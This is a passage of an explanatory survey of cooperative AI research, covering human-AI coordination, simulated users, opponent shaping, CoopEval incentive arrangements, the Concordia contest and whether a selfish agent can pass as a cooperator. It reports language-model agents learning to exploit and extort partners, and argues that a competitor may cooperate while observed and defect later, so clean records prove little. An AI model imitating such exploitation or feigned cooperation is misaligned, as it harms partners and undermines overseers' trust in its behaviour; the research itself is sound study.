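One method varies both the agent's training partners and the simulated kitchens they work in. It trains self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and then trains a new agent with them as partners. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

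Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with this agent and five rivals in two of the standard kitchens. Although it had never trained in either kitchen, it scored significantly higher than every rival. People rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also adjusted to its partner's ability. With a skilled partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, leaving the partner to bring another. With an unskilled one, it walked to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made.

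This is progress in adapting to strangers, but only within one small game in which each player can see everything. People also remain harder to work with than other agents. In a test with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that teams of a human and an AI generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, and attributed this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

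### CollabLLM and rewards for whole conversations

A chat assistant has the further problem that it doesn't know what its user wants, and the user may not have worked it out either. Ordinary RLHF, which rewards one reply at a time, gives it little reason to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation:

1. Start with an unfinished conversation in which the user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article or a working program.
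2. Let the assistant propose a reply.
3. Have a second language model play the user, with the goal in mind, and continue the conversation for a few turns. Repeat this to sample several ways the conversation might go.
4. Score each continued conversation. The score is the assistant's success at the goal, minus a penalty for length, plus a rating by another language model of how interactive the conversation was.
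5. Average the scores. This average is the reward for the reply, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies with high rewards.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that converts everything to lower case and removes common words, without asking whether the user wants this. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. A judge that rates single replies for helpfulness rates the finished code higher, although it is wrong. Both replies score zero on a test of immediate success, because the code fails and the question contains no code. After two more simulated turns, the question has led to a correct program and earns a much higher reward.

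In tests with simulated users, CollabLLM performed on average 18.5% better on writing, coding and maths tasks than the same model instructed to ask questions. These are relative gains on a small model. In maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the third assistant, which was the original model with an instruction to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

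CollabLLM also asks too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions that other researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. Some people in the user study had to repeat information they had already given.

### Simulated users and real ones

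CollabLLM was trained with a language model instructed to behave like a user. Such simulated users are easier to serve than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The simulated users gave all the details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the service agent made an error, they tried something else without complaint, whereas people pushed back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulation scored 76 and a new group of people scored 92.7.

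In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's training. They trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, and another was a language model they had further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote documents with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn.

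| Assistant | Compared with | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-played user | Original model | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | Original model | 58.1% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | Assistant trained with the role-played user | 57.3% |

Training with the role-played user thus made no measurable difference to real people, although the score AI judges gave the assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulated user. When tested with the simulated user based on real messages, this assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. The assistant trained with the role-played user had adapted to one partner's habits, which is much the same failure as the collisions in Overcooked.

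On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, giving the role-played user a range of personalities helped, but using a larger model to play the user made no significant difference. Larger models did help when Suh and colleagues trained them on real messages. The advantage was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

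Suh and colleagues used a different model and reward than CollabLLM did, and their participants compared replies instead of rating a whole session, so their study doesn't overturn Wu and colleagues' result with real people. But it is now hard to defend testing an assistant only with the kind of simulated user it trained with.

Data from real people doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues' comparison included UserLM-8B, a simulated user that other researchers had trained on the same collection of chatbot messages. It scored only 62 for resemblance to real customers, below many general-purpose models. People probably write differently to a chatbot than to an airline about a lost booking.

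### People's willingness to cooperate with machines

Even a well-trained assistant needs people to cooperate with it. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or an artificial agent that acted on a person's behalf. The type of partner made no difference in games played only once, but in repeated games people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent.

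The researchers also recorded what participants expected their partner to do. Those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit it by defecting when the partner was an artificial agent. In the dilemma from the first section, a player who does this gains 1 and the partner loses 3. Here the agent was playing on behalf of a human, who took the loss.

Other people defect because they expect the machine to be selfish. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment with five games in which people cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions. They played defensively because they expected selfishness, and both sides lost money. The two motives call for different remedies, because a record of reliable cooperation may reassure someone who fears betrayal but shows an exploiter that defecting is safe.

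People don't always cooperate less with artificial agents than with humans. In Japan, they have cooperated about equally with both. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people exchanged messages with GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and at first they cooperated about as much as pairs of humans had in an earlier experiment. Their conversations with the AI contained more explicit commitments about strategy and fewer social or emotional messages than conversations between people. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that conditional rules sustained this cooperation without the trust that develops between humans. Because the human pairs came from a separate study, some of the differences may have causes other than the partner being an AI.

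An AI agent doesn't have to be selfless for people to cooperate with it. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested AI agents with different personas on 1,152 people, who could talk with their partner before playing a prisoner's dilemma. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other humans, but "fair" agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one and slightly favoured their own, could close that gap.

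AI can also reduce cooperation between people. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied groups whose members could pay into a shared fund. Participants who weren't allowed to use AI paid in less when they knew others in the group might consult it. The proportion willing to match what others gave hardly changed, but participants expected others to give less.

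### Agents that always cooperate and agents that mimic

An AI that always cooperates may not make anyone else more cooperative if people exploit it. Hintze and Adami (2024) examined this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. The public goods game is a group version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either pays into a pool or keeps the money. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. If there are five players and the pool triples, a player who pays in 1 gets back 3/5, or 0.6, from that contribution and so loses 0.4, although all five gain if everyone contributes.

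The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* reports what happened in a simulation under three rules for the AI agents among the players. The players' strategies evolved over 10,000 generations, with the more profitable ones spreading.

When the agents always contributed, the other players became no more cooperative, because each agent's payment is worth 0.6 to every other player whether or not they contribute. Contributing therefore still costs a player 0.4.

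When players could set how cooperative the agents near them were, the players evolved to exploit those agents. They made the agents contribute but kept their own money.

Cooperation spread when the agents copied what the player did. Suppose that two of the other four members are mimics. When the player pays in 1, so do both mimics, and the game triples the total to 9. The player's share is 1.8, so contributing earns 0.8, whereas it would lose 0.4 if nobody copied. If all four are mimics, contributing is profitable whenever the game multiplies the pool by more than 1, so the dilemma disappears.

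The mimics in this model observe the player perfectly, which real systems can't do, and real people respond to norms and feelings as well as payoffs. When a mimic responds to one player's defection by keeping its own money, it also reduces the payout for everyone in the group who did contribute. The result supports designing AI systems whose help depends on how people behave, but a company might reasonably hesitate to sell an assistant that treats its users this way.

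### When a human and an AI do better together

Even when a human and an AI cooperate, the pair may do worse than one of them would alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that humans working with an AI did better on average than humans alone, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

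When humans alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination usually did better than either, but when the AI was better, adding a human usually made the result worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a doctor 80%. The doctor improves on the AI only by overruling it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A doctor who can't tell these cases apart will lower the team's accuracy, even if both are trying to help.

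Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks. That should make it harder for a human to add anything, unless people get better at choosing which parts of the work to do themselves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, also treats the benefit of combining people and machines as dependent on how an organisation divides the work and how far people rely on the machine. Training an AI to cooperate can't settle either of these, so even if its user cooperates fully in return, a patient may still be better off with only the user or only the AI.

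## How are AI agents brought to cooperate when their interests partly conflict?

Most of the game-playing agents in the previous section shared a score with their partner, but agents that act for different people, like Ana's and Ben's bidding agents, have no common score. Dafoe and colleagues, who proposed cooperative AI as a field in a 2020 workshop paper, call this a horizontal coordination problem because it arises between principals. They leave the vertical problem, between one principal and their machine, to research on safety and alignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation now funds researchers in the field and helps run contests.

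### Four things that cooperation takes

Dafoe and colleagues list understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as things that help agents cooperate, and illustrate each with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to predict whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication lets a car that is blocking a narrow car park tell the others that it is waiting for someone to pull out. Commitment matters when a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, because the driver in the next lane may be willing to make room only if the car is sure to move on. Institutions are the norms and rules that shape everybody's choices, such as a congestion charge.

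Agents that want the same thing can often cooperate just by talking, but talking is not enough when each wants the other to give way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Either can announce that they will drive straight on, and the other can pretend not to hear. But if one driver can prove that their steering wheel is locked, the other does best to swerve, because 0.5 is better than 0.

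In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly locks the steering wheel gives the other driver reason to swerve, which prevents a crash and also gets the first driver the larger payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, commitment can help both players equally, because if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. The same ability also makes threats work. Suppose a supplier's agent demands an extra $1,000 and threatens to cancel a delivery. Canceling would cost the supplier $2,000 and the buyer $5,000. The buyer can normally refuse, because the supplier would lose by carrying out the threat. But if the agent can bind itself to cancel unless it is paid, the buyer does better to pay $1,000 than to lose $5,000.

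There is good reason to distinguish an agent's ability to cooperate from its propensity to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An agent could have that ability and use it only when no other strategy serves its goals better. Dafoe and colleagues warn that research on cooperative capabilities may improve coercive ones as a by-product, and that agents that cooperate well may harm those they leave out. Developers also can't simply remove the ability to threaten, because cooperation often depends on the prospect of punishment.

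### Opponent shaping

Two ordinary reinforcement learners that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly tend to end up defecting every time, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If the other's behavior is fixed, a player therefore gets 1 more by defecting.

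An agent can do better if it accounts for its partner's learning. If A always cooperates, B learns that defecting earns an extra 1. But if A copies B's previous move (tit-for-tat), B learns that defecting gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other learns. LOLA, the method that introduced the idea in 2018, has the agent calculate how its opponent's next learning step would change the opponent's strategy, then choose its own strategy based on that change. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

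Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper method. It uses a standard quantity called the advantage, which is how much more a player can expect to earn in total after the moves in a round than it could expect before them. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent's move more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Duque and colleagues add a term for the opponent. They assume that the opponent is trying to maximise its own payoff and that it makes a move more often the more the move is worth to it. The argument then goes like this:

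1. Suppose the opponent made a move that turned out well for the agent, so the agent gains if the opponent makes that move more often.
2. The opponent will do so if the move is worth more to it.
3. What the move is worth to the opponent depends partly on what the agent does afterwards.
4. The agent should therefore now favour moves that are good for the opponent. If the opponent's earlier move turned out badly for the agent, it should favour moves that are bad for the opponent.

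The update rule replaces the agent's ordinary advantage with an adjusted one:

adjusted advantage = own advantage now + βγ × (weighted sum of own past advantages) × (opponent's advantage now)

The number β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape its opponent. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an advantage from n rounds ago has weight γⁿ in the sum. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the opponent. If the earlier round gave the agent an advantage of +1, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about +0.7, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier round gave the agent an advantage of −1, the adjusted advantage is about −1.7, so training makes cooperation less likely. An ordinary learner would use −0.5 in both cases.

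In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this rule learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two agents divide items they value differently. Ordinary learners claimed everything. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both payoffs divided the items well among themselves, but kept giving when a selfish agent exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted an opponent that always claimed everything.

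In a harder test, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the agent being tested shared the orchard with two other agents that over-harvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit the others scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best rival method 0.94. The researchers followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested the best of ten trained agents, so 1.63 is probably higher than a typical run would score.

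The cooperation is instrumental, because the formula multiplies the opponent's advantage by the agent's own past gains. The opponent's benefit counts for nothing if those gains sum to zero, and counts as a bad thing if they are negative. The rule also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Duque and colleagues proved that agents that have reached an equilibrium stay there under the rule, and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium.

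### Shaping with language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models from several families became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games the team tried. The models' earlier training on a great deal of text about fairness did not stop them from defecting.

In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If both claim all ten, each gets five coins, worth 27.5 on average, whereas each would average 50 if the coins always went to the player who values them more. The table shows what differently trained copies of one small model earned per round.

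| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own payoff | Same | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on both payoffs added together | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on both payoffs added together | Trained on own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on both payoffs added together | 44.9 | 37.1 |

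In the last row, the Advantage Alignment agent took some advantage of a partner that was generous without conditions. It would presumably do the same to a generous person, which makes this the most important row for anyone who would have to deal with such an agent.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment do resist exploitation, though. Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Another selfish agent, trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents, and the method failed when the team tried it on a model from another family without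 retuning. Training also requires the opponent's advantages, which a rival company is unlikely to hand over, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

Shaping can also make an opponent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model as a "shaper" to play against another that learned in the ordinary way. The shaper received a running summary of the games and updated only after its opponent had updated several times. In a prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up earning 1 each per round, while the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself.

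The researchers then changed one number so that the shaper's highest payoff came from mutual cooperation, and left the opponent's payoffs the same. Every run now ended in mutual cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86. Both experiments used the same training method, so an observer who knew only that an agent was good at shaping others couldn't predict which outcome its partner would get.

More recent work suggests that agents may learn to shape one another without any special rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that spent half their games with another learner and half with randomly chosen simple strategies. Each agent had to work out during the game which kind of partner it had, and adapt. These agents ended up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that trained only with another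 learner, or were told who their partner was, ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training agents in stages. A partner can extort an agent that adapts to it by cooperating only enough to make cooperation the agent's best reply, while keeping the larger share of the payoff. A new agent trained against an adaptable one learned to do this. When two agents that had learned extortion played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated. Someone who saw only a record of the finished agents playing each other couldn't tell that their cooperation began as attempts at exploitation.

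### Changing the game instead of the agent

The owner of a marketplace where agents trade usually can't retrain them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways to change the situation so that selfish agents have reason to cooperate. They used four games:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, starting from 1 each.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting by one step pays, until both reach 2.
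- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- A public goods game with three players, in which the pool grows by half before they divide it.

The first arrangement is repetition, in which the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. A player who defects first gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average.

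Reputation works similarly, except that players change partners every round and can look up a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's previous partners had behaved, and so on.

Under mediation, players may let a third party with a publicly known plan act for them. This mediator might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all players delegate, and otherwise defect on behalf of those who did. A player whose partner has delegated then gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone.

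Contracts attach payments to moves. If a player who defects alone must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use.

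Six language models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played in every possible combination. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the results below, a score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

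| Arrangement | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements, although repetition and the fuller kind of reputation require a high enough chance that players will continue. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what the models will do. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the new incentives openly, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's history. He adds that the ranking applies to these particular versions. A reputation system with an agreed norm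 for judging past behaviour might do much better.

These scores are weak evidence of the models' dispositions. Without an arrangement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The same models, unchanged, cooperated far more under contracts, and they explained their choices mostly in terms of their own payoff and equilibrium play. Their defection isn't good evidence of a selfish disposition either, because they had been instructed to maximise their own points. Tewolde calls the arrangements "morality-agnostic", which is useful to someone who has to accept agents from strangers without knowing what they want.

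An arrangement that helps agents cooperate may also help them collude. In the house sale described earlier, if Ana paid Ben $30,000 to stay out of the bidding, their deal would be a contract in this sense, and the seller would be worse off. Tewolde therefore wants future tests to record who benefits from the cooperation and who is harmed by it.

AI agents can also cooperate in ways that human players rarely can. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call for a game theory suited to them. For example, two agents that run on the same model may cooperate because each expects the other to decide as it does. In experiments that Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when given a score indicating that their partner made similar decisions. But an arbitrary score had about the same effect as one from a relevant test, so anyone able to fake a score could probably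 exploit the models.

### The Concordia contest

The agents in CoopEval knew the rules and payoffs, but agents in the 2024 Concordia contest had to find opportunities to cooperate in unfamiliar stories with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. All 25 teams used the same small language model, Gemma 2, and wrote only the code around it, which handled things like memory and planning. Another program, the game master, decided what happened after each character's action.

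The five kinds of story were about friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The teams could practise on published versions, but the organisers judged the teams' agents on new ones.

Each agent played two roles. As a "resident", it made up most of the group, alongside a few of the organisers' characters. This tested whether its cooperation lasted and whether uncooperative newcomers could undermine it. As a "visitor", it joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' characters and had to adapt to their customs. The organisers decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative in each story, and the score was based on the proportion of the group that behaved that way. This avoids comparing one character's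 welfare with another's, but it makes the score depend on how well the organisers judged what cooperation looks like.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores in each story. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in stories that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice stories, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to them. The contest used a single small model from 2024, so its results can't show how well current models would do.

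Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline, so the contest measured a capability that cooperators need but competitors can also use. For example, a worker who persuades colleagues to join a strike may raise everybody's wages, but a merchant could use the same skill to talk a customer into a bad deal.

### When a ranking rewards harm

The organisers of the Concordia contest also ranked the entrants, mainly with the Elo system used in chess. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains how a ranking can undermine a test of cooperation. Suppose that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any themselves. Doing so would not help a player who only wants points,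 but it could help one who wants a high rank, because the opponent may fall below it in the table. Such a player might even give up a few of its own points to do it.

The problem is worst with two entrants, because only the difference between their scores then matters. In our dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its rival 3, so it falls 4 points further behind. A contest between two entrants therefore turns the dilemma into a zero-sum game. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so it could never win such a contest outright. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments because they had many entrants, and it scored well by cooperating with many of them.

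Harming one randomly chosen opponent matters less in a larger field. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match is again close to zero-sum. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to harm opponents has been fairly unimportant in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but expects complex games to offer more.

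An entrant that takes the 100 points isn't necessarily spiteful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. The entrant may only want to win, in which case it would stop if the organisers paid it for its points. A spiteful agent and one that only wants to win would make the same move in the tournament.

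Oesterheld proposes splitting a contest's entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so an entrant can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent. The first stage of the Concordia contest had a similar safeguard, since entrants played with the organisers' characters and not with one another. But in the final round, the best agents played against their rivals for the prize.

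The split makes each strategy's score a less reliable estimate of how good it is, because each strategy meets only about half as many opponents. The split can also fail, because anyone with the published strategies can run a full tournament and announce an overall winner. If that brings prestige, entrants again have a reason to harm one another. Organisers could publish less, for instance only the two rankings without the scores, but readers then couldn't tell whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner or far behind.

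## Can a competitor behave just like a cooperator?

A competitor can behave just like a cooperator for as long as cooperating earns it more than any alternative, which in a repeated game may be every round. Tit-for-tat, for example, won Axelrod's tournaments by cooperating, and someone who cared only about their own score would have had good reason to submit it.

### When cooperation pays a selfish player

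In the dilemma from the first section, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner loses 1. Suppose that after every round there is a chance d of another one. Suppose also that a purely selfish player faces a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

If the player always cooperates, it gets 2 now, another 2 with probability d, another 2 with probability d², and so on:

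2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)

If it defects now, it gets 3 and then nothing, because its partner will defect in every later round and the best reply is to defect too. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3, which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. Planning to defect later doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

This threshold is low, since a game with a one-in-three chance of continuing lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. In the CoopEval experiments the chance is 80%, so cooperating is worth 10 in this dilemma, while defecting is still worth 3.

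A player who values each of its partner's points at least a third as much as its own would cooperate at any d. When d is above one third, the selfish player makes the same moves. But it cooperates only because of its partner's threat, so against a partner who cooperates whatever happens, it would defect from the start.

### Imitating a committed cooperator

The calculation changes if both players know which round is last. A selfish player defects in that round because cooperating can't benefit it later. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so selfish players defect from the start. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game.

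Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt is enough to explain this. Suppose B thinks there is a small chance, δ, that A is committed to tit-for-tat and can't play any other way. Otherwise A is selfish. The argument then goes like this:

1. If B has just cooperated, a committed A would cooperate now. So if A defects, B knows that A is selfish.
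2. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 for the rest of the game. A has gained 3 at most.
3. If A cooperates, B still thinks that A may be committed. While many rounds remain, this possibility makes it worthwhile for B to keep cooperating.
4. A selfish A therefore does better by acting like the committed type until the end is near.

With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that a selfish A imitates tit-for-tat with certainty whenever more than 5/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 10%, that is 52 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, neither player would then defect in about the first 950, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. The bound is loose, so cooperation could last longer. It also doesn't grow with the length of the game, so nearly every round of a long enough game is free of defection.

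During all those rounds, B learns nothing about A. Both types would have acted in the same way, so B's estimate stays at 10%.

Kreps and colleagues also showed that cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps pretending to be a cooperator, and B cooperates too because they both benefit. An observer would see two cooperators, although both players are selfish and neither is fooled.

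But the kind of doubt matters. If B suspects only that A enjoys mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that B is selfish, both players defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but isn't guaranteed. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat version with people, and it seemed to predict their behaviour well.

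### How much a clean record proves

An observer can work out what a record of good behaviour is worth with Bayes' rule. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that a system is a cooperator or a competitor, and that a cooperator never defects. If a competitor defects in a fraction s of the rounds, then after n clean rounds:

chance of a cooperator = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)ⁿ)

If the competitor always cooperates while someone is watching, s is 0 and the probability that the system is a cooperator stays at one half for every n. If the competitor fails to cooperate in 1% of rounds, it still has a 37% chance of cooperating in all 100 rounds, so seeing 100 cooperative rounds raises the probability that the system is a cooperator only to 1/1.37, or about 73%.

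| Competitor defects in | After 100 clean rounds | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% of rounds | 52% | 57% | 73% |
| 1% of rounds | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Real cooperators also make mistakes, which makes both clean records and defections weaker evidence of which type a system is. Suppose a cooperator accidentally defects in 0.5% of rounds and a competitor defects in 1%. If the observer starts out considering the two equally likely, 100 clean rounds raise the probability of a cooperator only to 62%, and a single defection in 100 rounds lowers it only to 45%.

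The formula also assumes that rounds are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. If the copies share a trigger for defecting that hasn't come up yet, a thousand clean records are little better evidence of cooperation than one.

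### Goals and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing what a system would do in every situation isn't enough to determine its goal. They describe behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases and errors. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal.

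If an agent always finds its owner the cheapest flight, three explanations fit its behavior equally well, no matter how many bookings we observe. The agent may want to save the owner money and be good at it. It may want to waste the owner's money but be so bad at it that it always does the opposite of what its goal calls for. Or it may have no goal and follow a fixed list of actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the first one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, and the third may be shorter than either. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation can't supply them.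 They were writing about machines that infer people's goals, but the proof applies equally to people who infer machines' goals.

The perfectly incompetent saboteur is easy to dismiss if the agent is competent at everything else, and people routinely make this sort of assumption about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept an earlier result that if an agent chooses optimally, watching it in enough different environments reveals its goal, apart from the choice of units. (Knowing the goal may still not tell us how the agent's acts affect others, as with the strategically equivalent games described earlier.) But assuming competence doesn't rule out a competent competitor imitating a cooperator, and even makes that explanation more plausible.

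This assumption may not hold for language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99–100% of the time in the first round and about 56–57% in the last. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. The drop suggests that the models cooperated partly for the sake of later rounds. The remaining cooperation could be goodwill, and the models' written reasoning did mention fairness even at the end. But the experiment couldn't rule out that the models weren't inclined to apply backward induction.

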